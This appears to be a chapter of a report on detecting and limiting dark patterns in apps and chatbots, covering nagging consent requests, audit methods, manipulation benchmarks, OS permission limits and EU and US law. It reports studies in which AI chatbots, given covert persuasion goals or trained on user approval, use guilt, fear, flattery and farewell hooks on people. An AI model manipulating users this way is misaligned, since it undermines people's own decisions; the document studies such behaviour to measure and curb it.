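The puzzle game's request for contacts looks the same the first time and the eighth, so a detector that sees only the eighth panel cannot detect the player's seven earlier refusals. *Dark Patterns and Consumer Protection Law for App Makers* (2026) treats repetition across several interactions as a key characteristic of nagging, and Nayak and colleagues exclude nagging from AutoBot because it spans several interactions. Timing poses a similar problem, because a screenshot can show confetti behind the panel but not that the game delayed the request until the confetti appeared.

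Some tools compare an app's screens to find dark patterns. One is AppRay, which Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) present in *From Exploration to Revelation*. GPT-4 explores the app by doing tasks such as registering, changing notification settings and signing out. A classifier labels each screen, and a set of rules then checks the screens before and after it. The team's data set contains 2,185 dark patterns from 100 apps, but only 149 of the patterns (7%) involve more than one screen. AppRay's average precision was 0.65 or 0.77, depending on whether common patterns counted for more than rare ones.

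AppRay's examples of nagging include pop-up adverts and requests to rate the app. A tool trained on these may learn to recognise pop-ups in general, including a first request that the user has not yet refused. It would then overcount nagging within a session and miss a request repeated a week later.

Other researchers have recorded longer stretches of use. For *AdsDP*, Shang, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected videos of adverts in iPhone apps and identified 15 types of dark pattern, 11 of them previously unreported. *Deception by Design* (2026) follows a hurried customer through a McDonald's ordering kiosk and examines whether the patterns accumulate, repeat or escalate from screen to screen. Because an order takes only a few minutes, this doesn't capture requests that a phone app can repeat over a year.

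A detector that follows a process also has to be consistent from step to step. In *DECEPTICON* (2025), every model tested spotted at least one dark pattern in 63% or more of the tasks that contained any, but accuracy ranged from 32% to 71% when the models had to identify the pattern correctly at each step. A tool that misses some of an app's repeated requests can still show that the app nags, but it will give the wrong count.

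### An audit with test accounts

To detect nagging and manipulative timing, auditors need to use test accounts for weeks and refuse every request. For the puzzle game, they might create accounts with stated ages of 13, 16 and 30. At each age, half the accounts would be new and half would have a month of prior play. The auditors would play on each account for 20 minutes a day and tap "Not now" whenever the game asked for contacts.

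The log would record every request, with its time, exact wording and available buttons, the number of earlier refusals, and what had just happened in the game. It would also record the moments when no request appeared. Otherwise, the auditors might see that most requests followed a win but miss that most levels ended in a win.

Suppose half of all levels end in a win, and 30 of the 40 panels in the log follow wins. If the panels' timing did not depend on the result of each level, and the panels were independent of one another, 30 or more would follow wins in about one audit in 900. The auditors could reasonably conclude that the timing depends on winning, but they could not tell whether a designer or an algorithm chose it.

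Finding out whether the game treats a 13-year-old differently is harder. If the game uses a bandit algorithm, two identical accounts may see different requests by chance. The auditors would therefore need several copies of each account, identical in everything except age. Five copies of the six types make 30 accounts, and playing them all daily for a month would take 300 hours for this one game, 20 times what Hassan and Assal spent on 30 apps.

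Software can do most of the work of posing as a user, but it needs supervision. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) describes an audit of advertising to minors on TikTok that used automated accounts. The team had to avoid bans, simulate realistic users, pay for machines that could analyse videos as they played, and monitor the accounts continuously. These demands limited the main part of the study to four topics, one location and ten days. Each account had a single interest, unlike a real teenager, and the team warns that TikTok may treat new accounts differently from old ones.

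Test accounts that always refuse can show how often an app asks, but not how many people give in. They also can't uncover a persuasion profile that depends on the user sometimes saying yes, so a few test accounts should accept minor requests to show what the app does next.

### Benchmarks for chatbots

Conversations have no buttons to measure, so researchers mostly look for manipulative cues in the text. *DarkBench* (2025) gives language models 660 prompts designed to bring out six behaviours, including flattery, attempts to keep the user talking, favouring the developer's own products, and "sneaking", which means changing the meaning of a text while claiming only to rephrase it. Other language models then label the answers, and on average they labelled 48% of cases as showing the behaviour being tested.

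That figure describes responses to prompts chosen to provoke dark patterns, so it doesn't mean that nearly half of what chatbots write is manipulative. The categories are also broad. A chatbot that talks as if it had feelings may mislead someone without weakening their reasoning. The paper acknowledges that its definitions and prompts may reflect its authors' views.

DarkBench scores one answer at a time, so it can't detect pressure that builds over a conversation. Akbulut and colleagues list several newer benchmarks that use longer exchanges. OpenDeception has AI agents talk to each other, DeceptionBench also examines models' written reasoning, and PersuSafety tests whether a model will refuse an unethical persuasion task. None of them has human participants whose minds could change, and Akbulut and colleagues wanted to include them.

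### Google DeepMind's experiment

A Google DeepMind study published in March 2026 tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky fund, chose between two invented health supplements, or considered a public policy such as police use of live facial recognition. They rated their opinion from 0 to 100 before and after learning more about the topic.

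The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three conditions. In the first, the person read cards that favoured one side. In the second, they exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Gemini, which had a covert goal of persuading them but instructions not to deceive them or invent misinformation. In the third, Gemini had a covert goal and explicit instructions to use manipulative cues.

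An LLM judge, a language model that labels text, then checked Gemini's messages about public policy for eight cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- othering and maligning, which means blaming or disparaging another group
- doubt about the people and institutions around the user
- doubt about the user's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

At least one manipulative cue was found in 30.3% of Gemini's responses when it had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only the covert goal. Fear, guilt and othering were the most common cues. So a model with a covert goal may use manipulative cues without being told to, though much less often.

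The table shows the percentage of people who began on the opposite side and then crossed the midpoint, calculated from the published counts.

| Condition | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information cards | 31 | 35 | 46 |
| Gemini with a covert goal | 46 | 62 | 41 |
| Gemini with instructions to manipulate | 49 | 65 | 55 |

In public policy and finance, both versions of Gemini changed significantly more minds than the cards did, and the small differences between the two versions were not significant. In health, Gemini with only a covert goal did no better than the cards, while Gemini instructed to manipulate did better than both.

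Participants could also act on their opinions. About 34% of those who read policy cards were willing to sign a petition, compared with 39% and 40% of those who talked to the two versions of Gemini. In finance, 52% of card readers put some of a small bonus into their chosen investment, compared with 60% and 62% of the two Gemini groups. Donations to a campaign group and spending on supplements did not change significantly.

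The cards make these comparisons harder to interpret. They were also one-sided, so the experiment measures how much more persuasive Gemini was than a short piece of advocacy. The cards differed by topic, and those on health imitated focus-group reviews and were unusually persuasive, which may partly explain why Gemini seemed weak there. Participants also found Gemini repetitive and less knowledgeable about health, possibly because its safety training made it cautious.

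Results also varied by country, so a test in one country is a poor guide to results in another. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the health and policy tasks, for instance, they were more likely to take action even though fewer of them strengthened their existing opinion.

### What counting cues can and can't detect

In the policy conversations, the share of responses with manipulative cues more than tripled when Gemini was instructed to manipulate, but the share of people who changed sides rose only from 46% to 49%. A detector that counted cues would rate the instructed version over three times worse, although both versions had almost the same effect on opinions.

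Individual cues didn't predict success reliably either. People were more likely to move towards Gemini's position in conversations where it disparaged a group or cast doubt on institutions, and less likely to where it appealed to fear or guilt. This doesn't show that fear backfires, because Gemini may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting. The researchers also tested many correlations without correcting for the number of tests, so some may be due to chance.

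Counting cues is still a reasonable way to measure what a model attempts, and attempts matter if manipulation wrongs people even when it fails. A company can also run the count before release, without exposing anyone to harm. But a low count doesn't show that a model is harmless. The eight cues don't include flattery, the omission of inconvenient facts, well-timed innocent questions, or the "one more thing" that kept people talking in the farewell experiments.

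If a developer trains a model to avoid the listed cues, the count may fall because the model has switched to cues that aren't on the list. Williams and colleagues saw something similar when filtering removed false claims about bookings but left subtler steering. Evaluators therefore need both the count and a measure of what people believe or do afterwards, preferably one the developer hasn't trained on.

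### Most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate detector produces many false alarms when manipulation is uncommon. Suppose, for illustration, that 8.8% of messages are manipulative, and that a detector flags 80% of those (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 90% of harmless messages (its specificity).

Out of 10,000 messages, 880 are manipulative and the detector flags 704 of them. The other 9,120 are harmless, but it flags 10% of these too, or 912. The share of flagged messages that are manipulative is

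704 / (704 + 912) = 43.6%

The same detector does much better or worse when the true share changes.

| Truly manipulative | Flagged per 10,000 | Correctly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30.3% | 3,121 | 2,424 | 78% |
| 8.8% | 1,616 | 704 | 44% |
| 1% | 1,070 | 80 | 7% |

A company that tested its detector on a model instructed to manipulate would therefore be misled about how well the detector works on ordinary chats. It would also overestimate how common manipulation is, since in the middle row the detector flags 16% of messages when only 8.8% are manipulative. If the company knows the error rates, it can correct this estimate by subtracting the false-positive rate from the flagged rate and dividing by sensitivity plus specificity minus one: (0.1616 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 0.088. The correction doesn't show which flags are wrong.

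A false flag becomes more likely as a conversation gets longer. If errors are independent, a harmless conversation of ten messages has a 65% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A second detector with the same error rates could recheck the flagged messages. If the two detectors' errors were independent, 86% of the remaining flags would be correct, but the pair would catch only 64% of manipulative messages. In practice, both detectors are likely to misclassify the same ambiguous sentences.

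### Checking the judge

Google DeepMind's 8.8% figure is the share of messages that an LLM judge flagged, so its meaning depends on the judge's accuracy. The researchers first tested the judge on clear examples that university experts had labelled, and it achieved an accuracy of 0.948, a precision of 0.928 and a recall of 0.938.

A second, harder set came from messages that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, so it left out the obviously harmless ones. On this set, the judge agreed with human labels only 57% of the time, and its precision was 0.70. Real conversations contain both obviously harmless messages and harder cases, so neither result measures how accurate the judge would be in use.

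The human labels were not much more reliable. On a small sample from the harder set, experts' agreement with the judge was 0.15 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and their agreement with laypeople was −0.046. Akbulut and colleagues take this small difference as a sign that the judge had captured something more stable than lay opinion. But 0.15 is still very low, and it suggests that people don't share a clear idea of where an ordinary warning ends and an appeal to fear begins.

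Because the judge checks for eight cues, it also has eight chances to be wrong about each message. If its false-positive rate were 1% per cue and its errors were independent, it would flag 7.7% of harmless messages, close to the 8.8% it reported.

In simulated conversations, Gemini talked to another language model playing the participant. When Gemini's only instruction was to help the participant decide, the judge flagged 1.9% of its responses. Even if all of those flags were mistakes, the false-positive rate was under 2%, so most of the 8.8% probably reflects a real difference in what Gemini wrote. The judge may still make more mistakes with persuasive messages, which are harder to classify than neutral advice.

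### Simulated users

With simulated users, researchers can cheaply run thousands of conversations and test how models treat vulnerable people without hurting anyone. The audit of companion apps' farewells used a simulated user. The simulated participants in the DeepMind study varied in knowledge and resistance.

With simulated participants, the judge found cues in 64.5% of responses when Gemini had instructions to manipulate and in 22.3% when it had only a covert goal. Both rates were more than twice as high as with real people. Akbulut and colleagues think the simulated participants behaved differently in conversation. The conditions ranked in the same order as with real people, so simulations may be good enough to show which of two models uses more cues. But they are a poor basis for estimating how often real users encounter cues, and they can't show whether a person would have changed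 their mind.

### What company records could add

The company that makes the puzzle game already has the information that a month of test accounts would try to reconstruct. It can record when the panel appeared to each player, what they tapped and how many times they had refused before. Nagging doesn't show up in a screenshot, but it may be the easiest dark pattern to find in a company's logs, because a short database query could count the requests that followed a refusal without a language model or a judgement about tone.

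Auditors can also use logs to study timing, if the logs include the opportunities that the game did not use. To learn why the game acted when it did, they would need the records of its experiments and the reward its algorithm was maximising. For a chatbot, they would need to know which version of the model wrote each message and whether user ratings had shaped its training. A regulator may need such records more than another list of suspicious screens, a point reflected in the title of a study of regulatory practitioners, *What I'm Interested in is Something that Violates the Law* (2026).

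Chat logs contain things that people told no one else, so handing them to outside auditors would create a new privacy problem. A company could instead run the auditors' queries itself and return only the totals, but the auditors would then have to trust that the data were complete.

Test accounts can check this. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) compared what automated accounts were shown on TikTok and Instagram with what the companies' data services for researchers later returned. The TikTok accounts collected posts between July and November 2024, but the researchers didn't query the service until the following spring, and some posts had disappeared by then. Auditors of the puzzle game could do the same with requests. If their accounts received 40 panels but the company's records showed only 25, they would know not to rely on the company's totals for other users.

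## Limits built into operating systems, apps and AI models

An operating system can stop some nagging without detecting it, while auditors may need to run test accounts for weeks to prove that an app nags. To read a phone's contacts, for example, an app must request access through the operating system, which shows the user a standard dialog and can then not show it again. Developers can still try to make users more likely to agree, or repeat the request where the operating system doesn't count it.

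| Request | What counts as a refusal | What the system blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Android permission | Tapping "Deny" twice | The dialog, while the app stays installed |
| Apple tracking prompt | One refusal | The prompt, until reinstallation (or for a year in the EU) |
| Apple rating prompt | Nothing, since the system counts displays | A fourth display within 365 days |
| Chrome permission prompt | "Don't allow" once, or closing the prompt several times | Requests from that site, lastingly after "Don't allow" and temporarily after closing |

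### Android's two refusals

After a user taps "Deny" twice in an Android permission dialog, the app can't show that dialog again for as long as it stays installed, according to Google's *Request runtime permissions*. If the puzzle game relied on this dialog alone, it could ask each player only twice.

But the game can show its own panel first, and open Android's dialog only for players who say yes to the panel. Android doesn't count a "Not now" on the game's panel as a refusal, so the game can show the panel again after every level. Suppose 3% of players say yes each time they see it, and 80% of those then tap "Allow" in Android's dialog. After 30 panels, just over half of all players have shared their contacts, and none of them has seen Android's dialog more than twice.

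In the forum thread *Android Question Runtime Permission once rejected*, someone asks whether users who refused a permission should reinstall the app. Another developer replies that most apps explain the request first and show the formal dialog only when the user seems willing. In a developers' chat, Gao (2022) described another way around the limit on repeated requests, a plan to send users to the phone's settings after their second refusal.

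Google advises developers not to link to the settings to change a user's mind, and describes persistent nagging to reconsider as disrespectful. The operating system enforces the two-refusal rule, but not this advice. The documentation doesn't report a measured effect for either.

### Apple's single tracking prompt

Apple is stricter about tracking, which means linking what people do in one app with data from other companies. According to Apple's documentation for *requestTrackingAuthorization(completionHandler:)*, the permission prompt appears only once, whatever the user answers, unless they delete and reinstall the app.

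Apple also has a rule against the trick that works on Android. An app may show its own screen before Apple's prompt, but that screen must have only one button, which must open the prompt and can't be labelled "Allow" (quoted in MacRumors' *Apple to Ban Apps That Reward Users for Enabling App Tracking*, 2021). Without a "Not now" button, an app can't find out whether someone would agree without using up its only request. A copy of Apple's design guidelines on Glama applies the same rule to requests for contacts, location and the microphone.

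An app can make only one tracking request, and its developers write part of the text, so they have good reason to work on the wording. In *ATTention Please!*, Mohamed, Arunasalam and colleagues (2024) analysed the requests of 4,000 iPhone apps. They found that 59% of the requests misled users, offered them an incentive, used confusing terms or failed to explain the purpose of the tracking. Apple's guidelines forbid all of these practices, but no technical barrier prevents them.

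The researchers also ran 4,680 apps on an iPhone for 30 seconds each while a program tapped the screen. They reached the tracking prompt in 2,836 apps, and 273 of these (about 10%) showed their own screen before the prompt. The short test may have missed some of these screens. In a survey of 114 iPhone users, people tended to think that refusing would protect all their sensitive data, including their email address and location, but the system strictly protects only an advertising identifier. The survey tested understanding, so it doesn't show how much the misleading wording increases acceptance.

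From iOS 27.2, apps in the EU can ask for permission to track users again a year after their last answer, instead of only once, according to *5 EU countries lose Apple's standard tracking prompt for a redesigned one* (Rijo, 2026). Users can still switch off all these requests in the settings. Apple attributes the change to agreements with competition authorities. In Germany, it agreed to remove "possibly discouraging symbols and wording" from the prompt (MacRumors, 2026). The new sample text avoids the word "track", but the button for refusing is plainer, changing from "Ask App Not to Track" to "Reject".

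The yearly rule applies equally to people who agreed and people who refused, but the app's developer chooses whom to ask and has no reason to ask people who have already agreed. If 20% of those asked agree each time, and the app asks only those who haven't yet agreed, 67% of users would have agreed after five yearly requests (1 − 0.8⁵). If the app had to ask everyone again each year, and only the latest answer counted, the figure would stay at 20%.

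### Three rating requests a year

Apple shows a user an app's request for a rating at most three times in 365 days, however the user responds, and users can turn these requests off (Apple's *Requesting App Store reviews*). Someone who has left a rating should see the request again only if a year has passed and the app has a new version, according to the rules quoted in *SKStoreReviewController.requestReview limits not working?*, a post on Apple's developer forum. When Apple introduced the system in 2017, users who had rated an app were never asked again, according to MacRumors' *iOS 11 Requires Developers to Use Apple's New In-App Ratings API* (2017).

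Apple limits how often apps can ask for ratings, but its *Ratings, reviews, and responses* advises developers to ask when users are most likely to feel satisfied, for instance after they complete a level. This timing matters less for ratings than for requests where users give away more, but the resulting ratings will be skewed in the app's favor.

The cap may also be unreliable. In 2026, several developers complained that the prompt was appearing too often. One reported in *requestReview() prompting repeatedly* that a user saw it roughly every day. Apple replied by asking for a bug report, and the cause remains unconfirmed. Other developers on the forum recommended that apps keep their own count, which would be sensible even if Apple's count worked.

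### Chrome's quieter prompts

In *"Shhh...be quiet!"*, Bilogrevic, Engedy and colleagues found that 74% of Chrome's permission prompts were from websites asking to send notifications. Users granted only 12% of these requests on desktop computers and 23% on Android.

Choosing "Don't allow" in a Chrome permission prompt puts a lasting block on the site, but many people close the prompt instead, which Google's *One-time permissions in Chrome* describes as a temporary block. Ng (2017) proposed in *Intent to Implement And Ship* that a third dismissal should stop the site's requests for a week. The site could then ask once more, and another dismissal would block it for another week. Someone who visited the site daily and always closed the prompt could therefore see it about 50 times a year. The current code of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, still describes such blocks as temporary,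 and it also counts prompts that people ignore.

Chrome can also make a request easier to overlook by showing a "quiet" prompt, a small label beside the address bar, instead of a box that presses the user to answer. *Don't Interrupt Me* (Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2024) describes how Chrome decides when to do this. Sites with the lowest acceptance rates get the quietest version. For other sites, if the user has seen at least four ordinary prompts in the past 28 days, a model predicts whether they are likely to agree, based partly on their earlier answers. Chrome uses this prediction to make requests less intrusive, though the puzzle game's maker could use the same kind of prediction to choose a good moment to ask.

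In the original test of 40 million users, the quiet prompts lowered the rate of refusals by 22.5% on desktop and 30% on Android, while acceptances fell by only 3.7% and 5%. So the change spared people many unwanted decisions, and websites lost few subscribers. The test doesn't show that quieter prompts stop people from agreeing out of fatigue, because it didn't measure whether they regretted agreeing.

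By June 2023, the newer model was assessing 43% of notification requests on desktop computers, and Chrome quietened 96% of those. Harbach and colleagues report that more than 99% of these decisions were right when checked afterwards. That figure is probably too high, because people who miss a quiet prompt can't accept it, even if they would have accepted a more noticeable one. In their survey of about 13,100 people, 51% hadn't noticed the quiet prompt. Still, 84% thought the quietening was at least moderately helpful, while 10% felt very uneasy about it.

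From version 155 on Android, Chrome makes all notification requests less intrusive, and a request expires if the user ignores it (Agarwal and Sartori, *Lighter notification prompts on Android*, 2026). Chrome also withdraws permissions that people granted earlier. Google's measures together cut notifications on Android by over 7 billion a day in 2026, according to Buonomo, Li and Davawala's *The multi-layered defenses that harden Chrome against abusive notifications* (2026). A single-tap "Unsubscribe" button alone reduced notification volume by 30% on supported Pixel phones, according to Google figures in Android Authority's *Here's how Chrome is quietly tackling annoying website notification spam* (2026). A website can still put its own request inside the page, where Chrome doesn't count dismissals.

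### Changing the product itself

Operating systems don't limit what an app asks for in its own forms or conversations, such as a companion's question about a child's school. Only the company that makes the app can build in those limits, and the simplest is to let users refuse permanently. Suppose the puzzle game added a "Never" button, and players used it for one in ten refusals. If the chance of a yes was still 3% each time, about 23% of players would have shared their contacts after 30 requests, compared with 60% without the button.

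Defaults matter for similar reasons. Before the tracking prompt, iPhones already had a setting that hid the advertising identifier, but it was off by default, and earlier studies cited by Mohamed and colleagues found that most people didn't know about it. Permissions that expire also limit how much data apps collect. Android offers "Only this time" for location, microphone and camera, and resets the permissions of apps unused for months. But granting permission more cautiously can lead to more requests, because a person who chooses "Allow this time" in Chrome gets the same question on the next visit.

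Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues (2019) tested batching notifications, or delivering them together at set times, by randomly assigning 237 people to different delivery schedules for two weeks. People who got their notifications three times a day reported feeling more attentive, more productive and more in control of their phones than those who got them as usual. Switching notifications off entirely brought few of these benefits and made people more anxious about missing something. The results are mostly self-reported, and the researchers didn't count how many requests participants agreed to.

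For chatbots, Joshi and colleagues recommend natural breaks, easy exits, and simulated emotion only for users who turn it on. They didn't test these recommendations, but the farewell experiment supports making exits easy, since people left sooner when the chatbot simply said goodbye.

Break reminders look much weaker. OpenAI added them to long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025, but its announcement included no evidence that they shortened sessions. The closest large test comes from online gambling, where Auer, Malischnig and Griffiths (2014) studied a pop-up that told slot machine players they had played 1,000 games in a row. Before the pop-up was introduced, 5 sessions in the data ended at that point. Afterwards 45 did, still only about 1% of the sessions that got that far. A later version with more personal wording raised the share of sessions ending there from 0.67% to 1.39%. Reminders might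 work better on someone who has been chatting for an hour, because gamblers who have just played 1,000 games are especially hard to interrupt. Some laws now require such reminders, though their effect may be small.

### Warnings and AI disclosure

The effect of telling people that they are dealing with an AI varies widely. In the loan-renewal calls mentioned earlier, disclosure at the start cut sales by 80%. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy that were labelled as written by an AI, labelled as written by a human expert, or left unlabelled. The arguments moved opinions by nearly 10 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference.

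Differences between the tasks may explain the gap. Someone who hears that a caller is a machine can hang up before the sales pitch, while participants in the policy experiment read the argument however it was labelled. Who is speaking can also matter less when people judge an argument than when they promise to repay or renew, because a promise is made to somebody. If this is right, disclosure protects people mainly by letting them avoid the conversation, and does little for those who stay. That includes companion users, who have chosen to stay, usually knowing that they are talking to software.

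The evidence on warning people about a tactic is also discouraging, even though a warning tells them what to discount and so ought to work better than a label for the speaker. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) warned people that political adverts had been matched to their personality, but the matched adverts kept their advantage over unmatched ones. Similarly, participants in the farewell experiments recognised the curiosity hook as manipulative and stayed anyway.

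### What AI developers promise and what they measure

Developers can build limits into a language model itself by training it not to pressure people. The three best-known developers have each published rules on this, but the rules target different things.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which lists model capabilities that call for extra safeguards. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, and severe harm on a large scale could reasonably be expected as a result. A companion chatbot that makes a million users feel slightly guilty for logging off would probably fall well below this threshold.

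The late-2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, says they should not steer users towards an agenda of their own, whether by psychological manipulation or by leaving out relevant facts. It also says they should support people's ties to others and not encourage isolation or emotional reliance. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a possible severe risk and chose to address it through the Model Spec and its usage rules instead.

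Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, comes closest to the definition of manipulation used here. It tells Claude not to exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's reasoning, and to appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. In doubtful cases, Claude should consider whether it would be comfortable telling the person how it is influencing them. Companies that build products on Claude may restrict what it does, but they may not instruct it to manipulate users against the users' own interests, for example with false urgency. If followed, this rule would stop the puzzle game's maker from having a Claude-based character plead for contacts.

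None of these documents shows how the models behave. Test results do, but they measure narrower things than the rules cover. Google DeepMind concluded in its report that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its threshold, and Akbulut and colleagues give the fuller results. Their experiments used small bonuses and petitions, because it would be unethical to cause participants serious harm. The researchers treat low-level effects as an indicator of larger risks, so it takes judgement to infer a risk of severe harm from a changed investment worth a few pence.

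OpenAI's October 2025 addendum to the system card for GPT-5, an older model, reports that an update raised the share of acceptable answers in difficult conversations about emotional reliance from about half to about 97%. An automated grader judged the answers against OpenAI's own standard, so the result doesn't show that users became less dependent. For Claude, the study by Sharma and colleagues is more informative in one respect, because it looked at real conversations. Severe cases were rare but did occur, so Claude doesn't always follow its rules.

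### Would a company limit itself?

A sceptic will say that these limits ask companies to act against their own interests. If a company earns money from adverts or from time spent in its app, every reminder to take a break costs it some revenue, and a manager whose bonus depends on daily users won't keep a feature that works. The weak break reminders fit this suspicion fairly well, because a company can add one, mention it to regulators, and lose almost no revenue.

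The usual reply is that annoying customers costs companies money too, and some evidence supports this. Agarwal reports in *Reducing notification overload for a quieter browsing experience in Chrome* that users interact with fewer than 1% of notifications, and that sites that send fewer of them are getting more clicks. The developer of a Czech timetable app wrote in *Urgent*, a post on Apple's forum, that the company estimated the malfunctioning rating prompt had led to dozens of negative reviews, and urged Apple to make the app ask for ratings less often.

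This reply applies only to pressure that people resent, so it doesn't cover the curiosity hook or flattery aimed at the few users who enjoy it.

Companies that make operating systems and browsers are better placed than app developers to impose limits, because they share the blame when a phone is full of pop-ups but don't receive the contacts that an app collects. But they also have their own products to protect. Germany's competition regulator found that Apple's tracking rules gave its own apps more favourable consent prompts than they gave other companies' apps, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Apple To Change App Data Consent Rules, German Regulator Says* (2026).

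## Laws on manipulative and repeated requests

Some legal rules limit the number of requests an app can make, much as Apple does with rating prompts. Others prohibit manipulation in general terms and leave regulators and courts to decide which apps have broken the rule.

### Rules that count requests

The EU's Digital Markets Act applies to "gatekeepers", a small group of very large companies that includes Alphabet, Apple and Meta. A gatekeeper needs consent before it combines a user's personal data from one of its main platforms with data from its other services. If the user refuses, or later withdraws consent, the company may not repeat the request for the same purpose more than once within a year. Read literally, this would let a company ask again a week after the refusal, provided it then stopped for the rest of the year. People usually summarise the rule as a one-year wait, however,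 and the Act's preamble supports that reading because it refers to one prompt a year.

The limit is strict on either reading. If 3% of users agree each time they are asked, about 17% would consent after a first request and one repeat in each of the next five years (1 − 0.97⁶). By comparison, 60% agreed over the puzzle game's 30 panels.

California's privacy law also requires a business to wait at least 12 months before asking consumers who have opted out of the sale or sharing of their personal information to opt back in. But the wait starts only after an opt-out, which consumers usually have to find and use themselves, and "sharing" means passing data on for targeted advertising. A game could therefore ask every day for a player's contacts for its own use. The law also doesn't recognise an agreement obtained through dark patterns as consent, which might help the player.

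The law also limits repeated calls by people. A 1977 US law forbids debt collectors to phone people repeatedly with intent to annoy, abuse or harass them, but it set no number, so courts had to decide how many calls showed that intent. A federal rule that took effect in 2021 presumes a violation if a collector calls more than seven times in seven days about a particular debt, or calls within seven days of a conversation about it. The presumption is rebuttable, so collectors can still defend calls that exceed these limits, and debtors can object to calls within them.

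This rule allows far more persistence than the two privacy laws. If a debtor answers the phone and refuses to pay, the collector can call again about a week later, or roughly 50 times a year. If each call had a 3% chance of getting the debtor to agree, 78% of debtors would have agreed by the end of the year. The automated caller in the Chinese debt-collection study was still phoning some borrowers almost twice a day after a year, which would have exceeded even this limit. But the US rule mainly covers firms that collect other companies' debts, so it usually wouldn't apply to a lender phoning its own borrowers.

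Rules that limit how often a company can ask are easy to check against its logs but also fairly easy to work around. A company can describe a slightly different purpose and start again, or ask for something the rule doesn't mention. A company allowed only one request a year also has more reason to time it well. Of these three laws, only the one on debt collection restricts timing, by presuming that calls before 8 a.m. or after 9 p.m. are inconvenient.

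### Repeated prompts under the Digital Services Act

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act bars online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The article names three practices on which the European Commission may issue guidelines. One is repeatedly asking users to make a choice they have already made, especially through pop-ups that interrupt them.

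This describes the puzzle game's panel almost exactly, but the article probably doesn't apply to the game. An "online platform" is a service that stores its users' content and shares it with the public, such as a social network or a marketplace. A single-player game doesn't do this, and neither does a companion chatbot in a private conversation. Small companies are exempt even if they run a platform.

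Article 25 also excludes practices already covered by the EU's data protection law or by its Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. A social network that repeatedly asked users for their contacts could argue that the dispute belongs under data protection law, because contacts are personal data. It is unclear which practices Article 25 still covers, and the Commission has used it most visibly against deception. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly because users could buy the blue checkmark that had once shown a verified identity.

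Nagging can still be illegal despite the exclusion. The 2005 directive bans "persistent and unwanted solicitations" by phone, email or other remote media, and the Commission's 2021 guidance connects this ban with nagging. But the ban was written with sales calls and faxes in mind, and a company can argue that a panel inside an app that someone chose to open isn't a solicitation by remote media.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

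The EU's AI Act addresses manipulation more directly, and it applies to AI systems whether or not they run on a platform. Its bans took effect in February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. To show a breach of Article 5(1)(a), a regulator has to establish four things:

1. A company has put an AI system on the market, put it into service or used it.
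2. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
3. The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

Under the Commission's non-binding 2025 guidelines, "purposefully" covers systems that learn manipulative techniques from their training data or from user feedback, even if no person intended this, although the word itself seems to exclude tactics that nobody planned. Williams and colleagues produced such a system when they trained a chatbot on simulated users' approval.

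Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, even if they use no manipulative technique. The ban again applies only if the system materially distorts behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Extreme poverty would count as such a situation. According to the guidelines, loneliness would not, because anyone can be lonely, though a company that exploits it may still breach point (a).

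Suppose a user tells a companion chatbot that they are going to bed, and it replies that it will be sad and alone all night. The table shows how Article 5(1)(a) applies to two people who get this reply.

| Element | An adult who stays for another half-minute | A depressed user who stays up most nights for months |
|---|---|---|
| AI system on the market | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulative technique | Probably | Probably |
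| Distorted decision | Arguable | Probably |
| Significant harm | No | Probably, if the lost sleep made the user ill |

The chatbot writes the same sentence to both, so the case depends on the harm. In the farewell experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, accusing users of neglect kept them in the chat 26 seconds longer than a neutral goodbye did. Every night for a year, that would add up to less than three hours. The Act's preamble allows for harm that accumulates over time, but three hours of extra conversation is hard to call significant harm.

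The second user's case is closer to an example in the guidelines, in which a companion app's emotional cues lead to addiction-like behaviour and possibly suicidal behaviour. Under the guidelines, regulators should consider how severe, lasting and reversible the harm is, and how vulnerable the person was. A regulator would still have to connect the harm with the chatbot's tactics, and depressed people often sleep badly anyway. It could instead argue that harm was "reasonably likely", without waiting for someone to fall ill, but then it would need evidence about months of use, and the farewell experiments lasted only about 15 minutes.

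One argument for such a high threshold is that, without it, a ban with fines of 7% of turnover might apply to a fitness app that makes its users feel a little guilty about skipping a run. But the threshold also means that the AI Act leaves most everyday manipulation, including nearly everything the puzzle game does, to other laws.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act*, which would cover much of this area. It would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation, keeping the existing bans and adding new ones. Unlike a directive, which each country has to write into its own law, a regulation applies directly in every member state. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have yet to take positions on the proposal.

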